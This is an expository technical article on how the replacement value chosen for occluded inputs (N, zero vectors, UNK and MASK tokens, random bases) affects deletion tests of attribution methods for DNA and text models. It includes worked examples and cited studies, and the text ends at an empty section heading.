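# Choosing the replacement value for occluded inputs in deletion tests

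## What a deletion test measures and how the replacement enters the score

An attribution gives each position of an input a score that estimates how much that position contributed to a model's prediction. The positions are pixels in a photograph, words or pieces of words in a sentence, and the letters A, C, G and T in DNA. A laboratory that trains a network to recognise where a protein binds to DNA may want the attribution more than the prediction. Such work often aims to generate new hypotheses, as Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) observe in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*.

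Attribution methods give conflicting results. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran five of them on three DNA models, and the average rank correlation between any two methods stayed below 0.4. There is no available ground truth to show which method is right.

The deletion test is a common way to evaluate an attribution without an answer key. A researcher replaces the positions with the highest scores, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls. A steep fall is evidence that the attribution is faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what the model actually used, whether or not that makes sense to a biologist. A model that takes 250 letters needs something in all 250 places, so the researcher has to supply a replacement value, and the model responds to that value as it does to any other input.

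The possible replacement values depend on how the model encodes its input. Many DNA models receive each letter as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and three 0s. A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), G is (0, 0, 1, 0) and T is (0, 0, 0, 1). Language models instead split the input into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and look up a learned vector for each. The tokens of DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA, generally span several letters. Kurth and colleagues therefore replaced whole tokens in DNABERT-2 and single letters in the convolutional network they compared it with, keeping the number of replaced letters equal.

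Much of what such models detect is motifs, short sequence patterns that a protein binds. A motif's letters can usually vary somewhat, so biologists write it as a table of letter frequencies, with one column per position. Regulatory motifs are typically shorter than 20 letters, and the one that the protein GATA1 binds has about six, according to Zhou and colleagues.

### The test on one short sequence

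Take the sequence CTGATACC and an imaginary classifier that gives it a probability of 0.9 of binding a protein whose motif is GATA. An attribution method scores the G at 0.3, the A after it at 0.2, the T at 0.2 and the next A at 0.1, and gives the four outer letters nothing. The researcher now replaces letters one at a time, in two separate runs. Most-important-first begins with the G and should lower the output quickly. Least-important-first begins with the outer letters and should hardly lower it until the end. If the attribution is good, the outputs might look like this:

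| Letters replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Plotting each row against the number of letters replaced gives a deletion curve. The curve's average height is one version of the area under the curve. It is 0.29 when the most important letters are replaced first, where lower is better, and 0.71 when the least important letters are replaced first, where higher is better. Both curves end at 0.1 because every letter has been replaced by then, leaving the same input of eight replacement values.

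Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the test in 2015 as "pixel flipping", using handwritten digits, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They scaled the images so that white was −1 and black was 1, and flipped a pixel by multiplying it by −1. Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance scores first made the classifier's score for the true digit drop fast, while flipping pixels with relevance scores near zero lowered it slowly.

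Later the same year Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs. They replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with uniform random values and wrote the score as an area over the curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the average over images of Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

Here f is the model's output, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. The replacements stopped after 100 blocks, about 16% of the image. For the single DNA sequence above, the formula gives 0.61 when the most important inputs are replaced first and 0.19 when the least important are replaced first.

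The name "deletion" comes from *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk and colleagues. They scored the area under the curve and added a reverse test, insertion, which starts from an uninformative input and puts the original pixels back.

The procedure has changed little since. Zhou and colleagues replace top-ranked DNA letters with N, the symbol for an unidentified letter, and compute the area under the probability curve. For the protein CTCF, on one of their models, the methods' curves separate within the first 20 to 50 replaced letters, where one would hope to see the effect of motifs. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, every method gets an area close to 1.0, the worst possible. They take this as a sign that none of the methods reliably finds the features behind those predictions. They may be right, but if the curves run to the end of the sequence, an area near 1.0 also means that the predicted probability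 stays high when almost every letter is N. The poor scores may then be due as much to how the model handles N as to the rankings.

Scores from different models are even harder to compare. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) compare two linear models of four binary features. One has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0 when all four features are present, and for both the exact attribution is the weights themselves. When features are deleted in most-important-first order, this attribution scores 0.75 on the first model, whose weight is more evenly spread, and 0.90 on the second, where one feature has most of the weight. Their version of the area leaves out the starting point. On real text classifiers, the best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is excellent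 for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the worst and best that any ordering could reach.

### The two parts of a drop

Every point on a deletion curve rests on one subtraction. Let S be the set of positions replaced so far and r the replacement value. The measured drop is

D(S, r) = f(x) − f(x with positions S set to r)

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) gives this same formula for occlusion, one of the oldest attribution methods, with a single position in S and zeros as the replacement.

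The drop mixes two things. Let m(S) be the model's average output when the positions in S hold plausible contents, drawn at random, and the rest of the input stays as it was. Adding and subtracting m(S) gives

D(S, r) = [f(x) − m(S)] + [m(S) − f(x with positions S set to r)]

A deletion test measures the sum of two effects, though a researcher testing an attribution wants only the first. The removal effect, f(x) − m(S), is the output lost because the original content is gone. The substitution effect, m(S) − f(x with positions S set to r), is the further change due to the particular replacement. When the substitution effect is positive, the replacement itself lowers the output and makes the attribution look better than it should. If it is negative, the replacement raises the output, so the test understates the loss from removal.

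When Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring pixels of a handwritten 3, they got an 8. The blank area on the left of a 3 is evidence for a 3, and flipping it draws in the strokes that make it an 8. The score for "3" falls partly because evidence has gone and partly because the picture now shows another digit, which is the substitution effect. Blurring is gentler but has the same problem. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) notes that a blurred patch may bias the model towards another class, or even towards the true one. Petsiuk and colleagues had a similar concern when they designed the insertion test. They put pixels back into a blurred image instead of a grey one because an oval patch of pixels on plain grey might lead the classifier to report a balloon, as Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) recount in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*.

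For DNA, Kurth and colleagues tried unknown, random and complementary letters as r, and cautioned that random ones might reintroduce patterns. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of r can also favour some attribution methods over others.

It would be convenient to measure the two effects separately, but the split depends on which contents count as plausible. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out three meanings that researchers give to an "absent" feature:

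- the average output over contents drawn from a reference distribution, whatever the rest of the input contains;
- the average output over contents that fit the rest of the input;
- the output for one fixed reference value.

A deletion test with a fixed replacement uses the fixed reference value r, so the test alone gives only D(S, r). Either of the averages could serve as m(S), but they agree only when the features are independent. Letters inside a motif and words inside a sentence are not independent, so the same model and sequence can have two different removal effects. A researcher who chooses a distribution can estimate m(S) by sampling from it, but the estimate is only as good as that distribution.

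Plausibility also matters because the input after replacement may be out-of-distribution, that is, unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output for it may be arbitrary. For example, a classifier still outputs a number for a sequence with forty N's in the middle, even if its training data contained no such sequence. Hama and colleagues report that Gomez and colleagues criticized deletion and insertion tests because the intermediate images look unnatural and do not resemble the training images.

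When a researcher compares two attribution methods on the same model with the same replacement, the substitution effect sometimes cancels. The area over the curve is an average of drops, so it too splits into a removal part and a substitution part. The substitution part is equal for both methods if it depends only on how many positions the researcher has replaced. If it depends on which positions, as it did for the blank left side of the 3, it stays in the comparison.

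### One position in an additive model

In an additive model, the output is the sum of the contributions from each position. Suppose the weights at one position are A = 3, C = 0, G = 2 and T = −1, and the original letter is A. For the removal effect, assume all four letters are equally plausible. Their average contribution is (3 + 0 + 2 − 1)/4 = 1, so the removal effect is 3 − 1 = 2 in every row below.

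| Replacement for A | Contribution afterwards | Drop | Substitution effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero vector | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Vector of four quarters | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform random letter, on average | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Random different letter, on average | 1/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| Complement, T | −1 | 4 | 2 |

The drop ranges from 2 to 4, although the model, the sequence and the letter are the same throughout. For the uniform random letter, the drop is an average over single draws that vary widely, giving 0 (if the draw happens to return the A), 3, 1 or 4. A test that draws one random letter per position therefore adds a lot of noise to the curve. Samek and colleagues repeated their random replacements ten times for this reason.

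If the neighbouring letters instead make only A and G possible here, with equal chances, the average contribution rises to 2.5 and the removal effect shrinks to 0.5. The complement still produces a drop of 4, but 3.5 of it is now substitution effect. The vector of quarters, which looked neutral under the earlier assumption, now has a substitution effect of 1.5. Both accounts are correct about the model, but they differ in what they assume would otherwise have been at this position.

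The all-zero vector can also produce very different deletion scores for two models that agree on every real sequence. If we add 10 to all four weights and subtract 10 from the model's constant term, its output on real DNA does not change, because exactly one letter occupies the position in any real sequence. The drop is still 4 for the complement and 2 for the quarters, but it rises from 3 to 13 for the all-zero vector. Because the all-zero vector is not a sequence, a model's outputs on real sequences do not determine its output on that vector.

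Even the correct order of positions depends on r. Hama and colleagues show that, for an additive model, the best possible order sorts positions by how much the output changes when each one takes its reference value. Suppose a second position, next to the one above, holds a C and has weights of 2.5 for C, −2.5 for T and 0 for the other two letters. Replacing the C lowers the output by 2.5 whether the replacement is the all-zero vector, the quarters or the complement. Replacing the A lowers it by 3 or 4 with zeros or complements, so the A should rank first, but by only 2 with quarters, so the C should rank first. An attribution method that ranked the A first would pass one test and fail the other, even though it made no mistake about the weights.

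### A detector that needs all four letters

Networks that recognise motifs are not additive, because half a motif may contribute nothing to the output. For example, a detector might read only the four middle letters of the earlier sequence, CTGATACC. It counts the letters that match GATA and outputs 1 if the count reaches 4 and 0 otherwise.

If we replace the first A of GATA with a vector of four quarters, the total is 3 + 0.25 = 3.25, so the detector doesn't fire and the drop is 1. If we replace it with a uniform random letter instead, one draw in four restores the A and the detector fires, so the average output is 1/4 and the average drop is 3/4. These two replacements gave the same answer in the additive model. They differ here because using the vector of quarters averages the inputs and then runs the model once, while drawing random letters runs the model many times and averages the outputs.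 The two procedures agree for every set of positions and every distribution of letters only if the model is additive.

One exception is a detector that multiplies its four match scores. When one letter is replaced by quarters, it would output 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 1/4, the same as its average output over random letters. The two would also agree when several letters are replaced, as long as the random letters are drawn independently. Hama and colleagues describe how to give any function of binary inputs this property by interpolating between its values at the real inputs. The computation doubles with each additional binary input, so the method is impractical for a sequence of a few hundred letters.

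The detector also shows that when letters interact, the replacement can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. With quarters as the replacement, the output drops all the way when the first of the four motif letters is replaced, so the other three appear to contribute nothing. Any ranking that starts with a motif letter therefore gets a perfect score, even if it puts the other three last. With random letters, considering only these four places, the expected output falls more gradually, to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256.

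When features interact, a principled ranking can score worse than another ranking. Shapley values divide a prediction among features by averaging what each adds over all possible orders of adding them. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three features whose separate effects are 3, 2 and 1, and with a negative interaction between the two strongest. If the interaction is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. In the insertion form of the test, where a larger area is better, the Shapley order scores 11, while swapping the last two features scores 11.5. They do not consider either the Shapley values or the test to be in error, because the Shapley value and the area weight interactions differently. A somewhat worse score is therefore weak evidence against an attribution.

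### Networks whose strategy is known

When an attribution for a trained network looks strange, it may still be correct, because the network itself may be strange. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) removes this doubt by using LSTMs whose weights were set by hand rather than trained, so that each network's strategy was known in advance. An LSTM processes a string one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

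One of the tasks uses strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The correct answer is True if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with gaps allowed. The string aacb is True because an a comes before a b, and the c is irrelevant. Hao built two networks for the task. One keeps running counts of the letters and pairs. The other imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. Both classify every string correctly.

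Hao then computed attributions with five methods, including occlusion with an all-zero vector. In the counting network, a zero vector leaves the counts unchanged. Occlusion gives the b a positive score and the c a score of zero. But each a also scores zero, since with one a gone the other still forms the pair. No replacement value would fix this, because the a's are redundant and occlusion removes one symbol at a time. A most-important-first deletion test would also miss the problem, because it removes the b first and the answer flips at once. A least-important-first test reveals the problem. It removes both a's before the b, and the answer flips while it is still removing supposedly unimportant symbols.

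In the automaton network, replacing a symbol with a zero vector resets the memory to zero, which is the code for the starting state. Occluding one symbol therefore also erases everything before it, and the symbol gets a nonzero score exactly when the symbols after it, taken alone, give a different answer from the whole string. For aacb, occluding the c leaves only the b to process, so the answer changes to False and the c gets a nonzero score. With any letter in place of the c, however, the string would still contain an a followed later by a b, and the answer would still be True. The removal effect is therefore zero under every distribution of replacement letters, and the entire drop is substitution effect. This is a rare case in which the split between the two effects does not depend on which replacements are considered plausible.

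Hao also ran a deletion test that needs no replacement value. In this task, cutting out a symbol and closing the gap leaves a valid string, which isn't possible for a DNA classifier with a fixed input length. Hao cut out the highest-scoring symbol, recomputed the attribution, and repeated this until none of the four pairs remained. Over 100 random strings, this required removing 42.7% of a string on average with the best possible order and 96.1% with a random order. Occlusion needed 61.8% on the counting network. On the automaton network, occlusion, which had attributed the result to the c, needed 52.6%, while the other four methods all needed about 95%.

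## Replacing with an unknown or mask token

For a model with a fixed input length, replacing a symbol with an unknown token seems to be the closest alternative to deleting it. The token keeps the other symbols in their positions, and it isn't one of the symbols that make up motifs or words. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (Badger, 2022) recommends occluding with a character that appears nowhere in the dataset, since a familiar one could add unwanted information and distort the scores.

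That advice keeps known patterns out of the input but doesn't make the new character neutral, because its effect depends on how training affected the numbers that encode it.

### What the model receives

One-hot DNA inputs have one slot for each of the four bases, so N, the symbol for an unknown base, needs a special code. It can be encoded as all zeros or as 0.25 in each slot. In the first layer of a network, as in the additive model, the all-zero vector contributes nothing, while the 0.25 vector contributes the average of the four bases' weights.

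No real letter is encoded as either vector. As Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) explain in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, the four numbers for a real letter always sum to 1, so the data lie on a flat surface, called a simplex, inside a four-dimensional space. The real letters are at the corners of this surface and the vector of quarters is at its centre. The vector of zeros is off the surface, which is why real sequences did not determine the additive model's output for it.

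Majdandzic and colleagues studied how networks behave off the surface by looking at gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. At about 20–40% of positions the gradient pointed more than 30° away from the surface, and at 5–15% it pointed more than 60° away. Larger random starting weights made this worse. Gradients describe only small changes, and replacing a letter with zeros is a large one, so these figures are a reason to be wary of the all-zero code but don't measure its effect.

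N can also have its own slot. Badger compared two ways of encoding missing table entries, a placeholder character with its own slot and an all-zero vector, and found no significant difference in the models' performance. But those models were trained on data that included the placeholder. If a character never appears in the training data, its slot is always 0, so the data has no effect on the weights attached to it. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. A researcher who follows the advice to use an absent character may therefore be adding a random vector to the first layer.

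In language models, the special tokens have learned vectors like any other token. UNK stands for text that the tokenizer cannot represent. Most tokenizers can build almost any word from smaller pieces, so UNK is rare in training, and RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer never produces it from ordinary text. PAD fills short inputs up to a common length. Models normally ignore padded positions, so training hardly shapes its vector either. MASK gets plenty of training, but as a marker for a token that the model should guess.

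Replacing inputs with N's can be just as troublesome when the network has seen N's in training. In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how active a gene is from the DNA around its start and end. They replaced all protein-coding sequence with N's so that the network could not recognise families of related genes, and they added N's wherever an input ran past the end of a chromosome. Runs of N's therefore marked coding sequence or the end of a chromosome, so if someone blanked out part of a regulatory region with N's, the network might respond as if coding sequence had moved there. When Rockenbach and colleagues tested how much each region contributed, they replaced it with random sequence and left the existing pattern of N's unchanged.

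### Cutting out and blocking attention

Text models accept inputs of different lengths, so a researcher can delete a word rather than replace it. In models that use attention, each token collects information from the others in proportion to weights that sum to 1, so a third option is to block attention to the word by setting the weights on its token to zero. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) averaged their results over deletion, attention blocking and MASK replacement. Averaging makes the results less dependent on any one method, but it hides how much the methods disagree.

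Suppose a token's attention weights on three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the software blocks the first word before it normalises the weights, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Blocking adds no new symbol and leaves the neighbours in their positions. Deleting the word also redistributes the weights, but it moves the neighbours closer together. Replacing the word with UNK may change the other weights less, because UNK receives a share of the attention, but the model then mixes UNK's vector into its result. Convolutional networks, which are common for DNA, have no attention to block.

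Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) argue in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* for replacing a word with UNK because this disturbs the context less than removing the word. In their example sentence, the attention from "metric" to "amazing" rises from 0.07 to 0.12 when they remove "is", but only to 0.08 when they replace "is" with UNK. This example covers only one pair of words in one sentence, and it measures attention, whereas a deletion test measures the model's output.

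Replacing words with an unknown token can affect a model's output quite differently from deleting them. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) describes a sentiment classifier that gives the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with UNK lowers the probability to 71.7%, while deleting them lowers it only to 88.0%. The same words are lost either way, so the gap of about 16 percentage points comes entirely from the method of removal.

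### Mask tokens and models that have none

BERT was pretrained to predict hidden tokens, with MASK replacing roughly one token in eight, so a few MASKs in a sentence are normal input for it. Mylonas and colleagues still prefer UNK because, they argue, a model trained to fill in MASK with fitting words will make the measured drops too small.

Whether the drops are too small depends on what "absent" means. If the removal effect is defined as the loss relative to contents that fit the rest of the input, a model that infers the missing word from its context roughly meets that definition. The drop should then be small for a word that can be predicted from the rest of the sentence. If "absent" means that the model should have no information about the word, the objection holds.

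A more practical problem with MASK is that it may be unfamiliar to the model again by the time of the deletion test. Researchers usually turn a pretrained model into a classifier by fine-tuning it on complete sentences with class labels. Unless they also include masked sentences, the new classification layer is never trained on inputs containing MASK, and nothing in the training objective preserves the model's earlier response to it. Even the pretrained model was rarely trained on inputs in which most tokens were MASK, and every deletion curve that runs to the end produces such inputs.

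Models in the GPT family learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, without filling in blanks, so they often have no mask token. To make such models fill in blanks, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, had to add a mask token to the vocabulary and fine-tune the models on sentences with 5–50% of the tokens hidden.

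They also measured how unusual altered film reviews look to Gemma-2b, a small next-token model from Google. They counted a review as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original reviews. For a version of Gemma that follows general instructions, the share of out-of-distribution reviews depended on the method of removal and on which attribution method had chosen the tokens:

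| Method of removal | Out-of-distribution reviews |
|---|---|
| Cutting out | 20–81% |
| Blocking attention | 63–81% |
| MASK | 93–99% |
| UNK | 97–100% |

By this measure, UNK is worse than cutting out, although Mylonas and colleagues expected the opposite. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a next-token model gives a very low probability to a symbol that never appears in ordinary text. Each UNK can therefore make the whole review improbable, even if it hardly affects the model's prediction about the film.

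For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, the share was at most 2.3% with each of the four methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to altered inputs. But they cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise unusual text, so the low figures may mean only that the fine-tuned model no longer detects that altered inputs are unusual.

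### When one N changes several tokens

The argument that an unknown symbol keeps positions aligned assumes one token per letter. DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring symbols that often occur together, so that common stretches of DNA become single tokens. Suppose it splits CTGATACC into CT, GATA and CC, and a researcher replaces the T of GATA with N, giving CTGANACC. Merges learned from ordinary DNA don't include N, so GATA can no longer form, and the A after the N may join the letters to its right. The model might then receive CT, GA, N and ACC.

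Changing one letter has removed two of the three original tokens and added three new ones. GA and ACC are ordinary tokens with learned vectors, so the model may treat them as evidence for or against binding. The replacement has therefore introduced known symbols, which using N was meant to prevent.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, identify this as a flaw in deletion tests that compare DNABERT-2 with HyenaDNA, which uses one token per letter. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests on both models. HyenaDNA always receives the same number of tokens, but the number DNABERT-2 receives grows about fourfold once 300 of 512 letters are N. DNABERT-2's deletion curve therefore reflects both the lost evidence and the new segmentation.

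According to Han and Kim, this effect does not depend on the order of replacement, so it narrows the differences between attribution methods. But they also observe that it depends on which positions become N, so it could favour some methods over others. Ten N's in a row break up only the few tokens they overlap, while ten scattered N's can break up ten. An attribution with scattered high scores might therefore produce a steeper fall than one that highlights a compact motif, even if it covers less of the evidence. Replacing whole tokens, as Kurth and colleagues did, avoids the problem, but single letters can then no longer be tested.

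Tokenization may also make DNABERT-2 sensitive to ordinary letter changes. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) compares it with four versions of the original DNABERT, each of which splits DNA into overlapping chunks of a fixed length, from three to six letters. A changed letter alters several of these chunks but never moves their boundaries. The paper measures how similar the pattern of distances between a model's internal representations remains after 1% of the letters are changed. The similarity score was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the fixed-length versions and 0.449 for DNABERT-2. This gap is consistent with an effect of re-segmentation, but DNABERT-2 is also larger and has a different design, so the tokenizer may not be the only cause.

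### Repeated UNK replacement in text classifiers

Crothers and colleagues studied what happens when UNKs accumulate. They used eight classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa each fine-tuned for four tasks. For each input, they ranked the tokens with integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then replaced tokens with UNK, starting with the most important, until the predicted class changed, and recorded the share of tokens replaced. Fidelity is 1 minus the average share, so a model whose predictions change early gets a high score. An input whose class never changes has a fidelity of zero, even if the attribution is good.

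The table gives their results in percent. Macro F1 measures classification performance and gives every class equal weight.

| Task | Model | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Class never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0 |
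| Toxic news-site comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Toxic news-site comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0 |
| Tweets on climate change | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5 |
| Tweets on climate change | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0 |

The two classifiers of Wikipedia comments perform almost equally well on real comments, but they respond very differently to UNK. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment should rarely make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's unchanged answer therefore looks sensible, but the test penalises it.

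BERT's higher score is harder to defend. Its prediction changed for 91% of the inputs. If the sample had the same mix of comments as the dataset, and BERT classified most of them correctly at first, then roughly four in five inputs were inoffensive comments that BERT labelled as toxic after the researchers replaced words with only UNKs. The loss of words alone is unlikely to explain so many changes. This classifier probably tends to predict "toxic" when the input contains many UNKs, which is an effect of the substitution and tells us little about the attribution.

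The output can also recover as removal continues. In the phrase about beautiful images, the probability of "positive" fell to a low of 71.7% after three UNKs, then rose to 94.8% when "words" was the only real word left. If a deletion curve continued to this point, the recovery would worsen the attribution's score, even though the attribution had ranked the most influential words first.

Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal representations before and after replacement to find out whether such inputs are out-of-distribution. As UNKs accumulated, the representations moved away from the average for the original data and became more alike. For film reviews, which average about 12 tokens, two UNKs put an input far outside the region of the training data. The Wikipedia comments average about 97 tokens, so each UNK had less effect, but many more were needed to change the class. On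 these comments, RoBERTa's representations moved less than BERT's, which fits RoBERTa's more stable predictions. Crothers and colleagues infer that the unfamiliar representations may cause many of the class changes. This is plausible, but they show only that the two occur together.

Further training can greatly change the fidelity score. The RoBERTa classifier for news-site comments initially scored 5.0. After training on examples altered to fool it, the same kind of model scored between 60.3 and 86.9 on ordinary comments, depending on how the examples were altered. Crothers and colleagues would therefore call the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" rather than interpretability. They advise against using the score to compare models but still consider it useful for comparing attributions on a single model.

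### N and the other three bases in a maize model

N does work cleanly in some models. Tu, Mejía-Guerra and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing the maize leaf regulatory network using ChIP-seq data*, predicted where 104 proteins bind to maize DNA. Their models count every 7-letter string, or 7-mer, in a sequence and give each one a weight. Tu and colleagues replaced the letter at each position with N to get an occlusion score, and with each of the other three bases in turn to get a mutagenesis score.

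Except near the ends of the sequence, each letter belongs to seven overlapping 7-mers. Replacing a letter with N removes those seven from the count without adding any, while replacing it with another base removes the same seven and adds seven new ones. Missing 7-mers are normal for the model, because any given sequence lacks most of the possible 7-mers.

The model adds up its evidence on the log-odds scale, a transformation of probability on which contributions sum. Suppose the original letter is A and its seven 7-mers together contribute 2.0. With invented values for the other bases, and ignoring any rescaling of the counts, the scores would be:

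| Replacement for A | Contribution of the new 7-mers | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| N | none | 2.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| G | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| T | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The occlusion score, from replacing the letter with N, measures how much of the prediction rests on 7-mers that include this letter. The mutagenesis scores show what a particular mutation would do. Changing A to T hardly matters here because the new 7-mers suit the protein almost as well as the old ones. A plant breeder choosing which letter to edit would want the mutagenesis scores, while someone checking whether the model used this stretch of DNA would want the occlusion score.

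Even this N has a substitution effect under the definition used for the additive model. If all four letters are equally plausible, their average contribution is (2.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.8)/4 = 0.9. The removal effect is then 1.1, and the substitution effect is the other 0.9 of the drop, because N contributes nothing where a real letter would contribute 0.9 on average.

Tu and colleagues replaced one position at a time. In a deletion test on the same model, the first N would remove seven 7-mers, but a second N next to it would remove only one more, because the first N would already have removed the other six that contain that position. The curve would fall steeply at the first letter of a binding site and then flatten, even if every letter mattered equally.

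## Replacing with a random symbol

Replacing an occluded position with a random letter avoids the question of how to encode N and requires no special token. Every draw is A, C, G or T, so each position remains a one-hot vector, and the model applies weights that it learned from real sequences. The sequence as a whole may still be unlike anything in the training data.

This advantage is smaller for DNABERT-2, because even an ordinary letter change can alter its tokens, as *VANDAM* (2026) notes in a comparison of DNA models on single-letter mutations.

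The other argument for random letters is statistical. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input. Some fill the gap with a default value, and others average the model's output over many possible contents. The average estimates what the model would predict without the information at those positions, which is the m(S) of the earlier formula. If a researcher draws the letters from the same distribution that defines "plausible", the average substitution effect is zero by definition. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats every replacement rule as an average over some distribution, including a fixed replacement, which is a distribution with one possible outcome. Much therefore depends on which distribution the letters come from.

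### Choosing the distribution

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists methods that replace missing features with values drawn uniformly, from each feature's own frequencies, from whole real examples, or from values that fit the rest of the input. For DNA, the simple options are to draw from all four letters with equal probability, only from the three letters that differ from the original, or from all four in proportion to how often each occurs in some background DNA.

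A uniform draw picks the original letter one time in four, which leaves the input unchanged. At a single position, the average drop from uniform draws is therefore three quarters of the average drop from draws that exclude the original. In the additive model above, the two averages were 2 and 8/3. For an additive model, this ratio is the same at every point on the deletion curve, so the choice between the two kinds of draw cannot change which attribution scores better. When letters interact, the ratio varies. For the GATA detector, it is 3/4 after one motif letter is replaced and 15/16 after two.

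For a single position, the effect of random replacement can be computed exactly, without sampling. In silico mutagenesis runs the model on all three alternatives to the original base. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) then subtracts the mean over the four bases, and the resulting value for the original base is its removal effect under uniform draws. Ten positions together have 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, so a deletion test has to sample.

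Background frequencies matter when a model can use the DNA's composition as evidence. Kurth and colleagues tested their models on human promoters, the stretches of DNA near a gene where the cell starts copying it into RNA. G and C make up 62% of the letters in the promoters and 48% in the other sequences, and the explanations suggest that the models use this difference. Letters drawn uniformly are 50% G and C on average, so they make a promoter look more like the other class even if the replaced letters belonged to no motif.

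Drawing with the promoters' own frequencies avoids this shift, but avoiding it may not be desirable. If composition is part of the evidence the attribution should account for, a replacement that preserves it hides the loss of that evidence. Drawing this way also restores some motifs more often. If G and C each have a frequency of 31%, a given six-letter word made only of G's and C's returns about once in 1,100 draws, compared with once in 4,096 for uniform draws.

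Independent draws also ignore the relation between neighbouring letters in real DNA. Mrázek and Karls (2019, *In silico simulations of occurrence of transcription factor binding sites in bacterial genomes*) generated random versions of bacterial genomes and counted sequences resembling the binding sites of 43 regulatory proteins. Versions that matched only the genome's overall share of G and C contained fewer matches than the real genomes, and matching the composition of each gene separately helped only slightly. When the random versions also reproduced the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs and of codons, the three-letter units of genes, the number of weak matches agreed with the real genomes for nearly all the proteins.

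### Restoring the original pattern

A random letter can restore the pattern the researcher meant to remove. If the researcher redraws k letters of a motif uniformly, all k return to their original values with probability 4⁻ᵏ. This is why the GATA detector's expected output fell to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/64 for one, two and three redrawn letters.

Restoration therefore matters mainly when the test has replaced only one or two letters of a motif. This is often the case early in a most-important-first run, especially if the attribution gives a high score to one letter in each of several motifs. Suppose a model's output falls by a third for each of three motifs broken, and the ranking starts with one letter from each. Three replacements with N break all three motifs, while three uniform draws break only 2.25 on average. If the ranking instead starts with three letters from a single motif, N always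 breaks that motif and uniform draws break it with probability 63/64, so restoration has almost no effect.

Uniform draws also distort the horizontal axis of the curve. When the test has replaced 20 letters, on average five of them are unchanged.

Drawing from the other three letters prevents an exact restoration, but it can still produce a working motif because many motifs have interchangeable letters. If a protein binds either A or G at some position and the original is A, the draw picks G one time in three. Uniform draws are also more likely to restore a working motif when the protein tolerates a mismatch. Redrawing all four letters of GATA restores the exact word with probability 1/256, but matches at least three letters with probability 13/256, or about 5%.

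### Creating a new pattern

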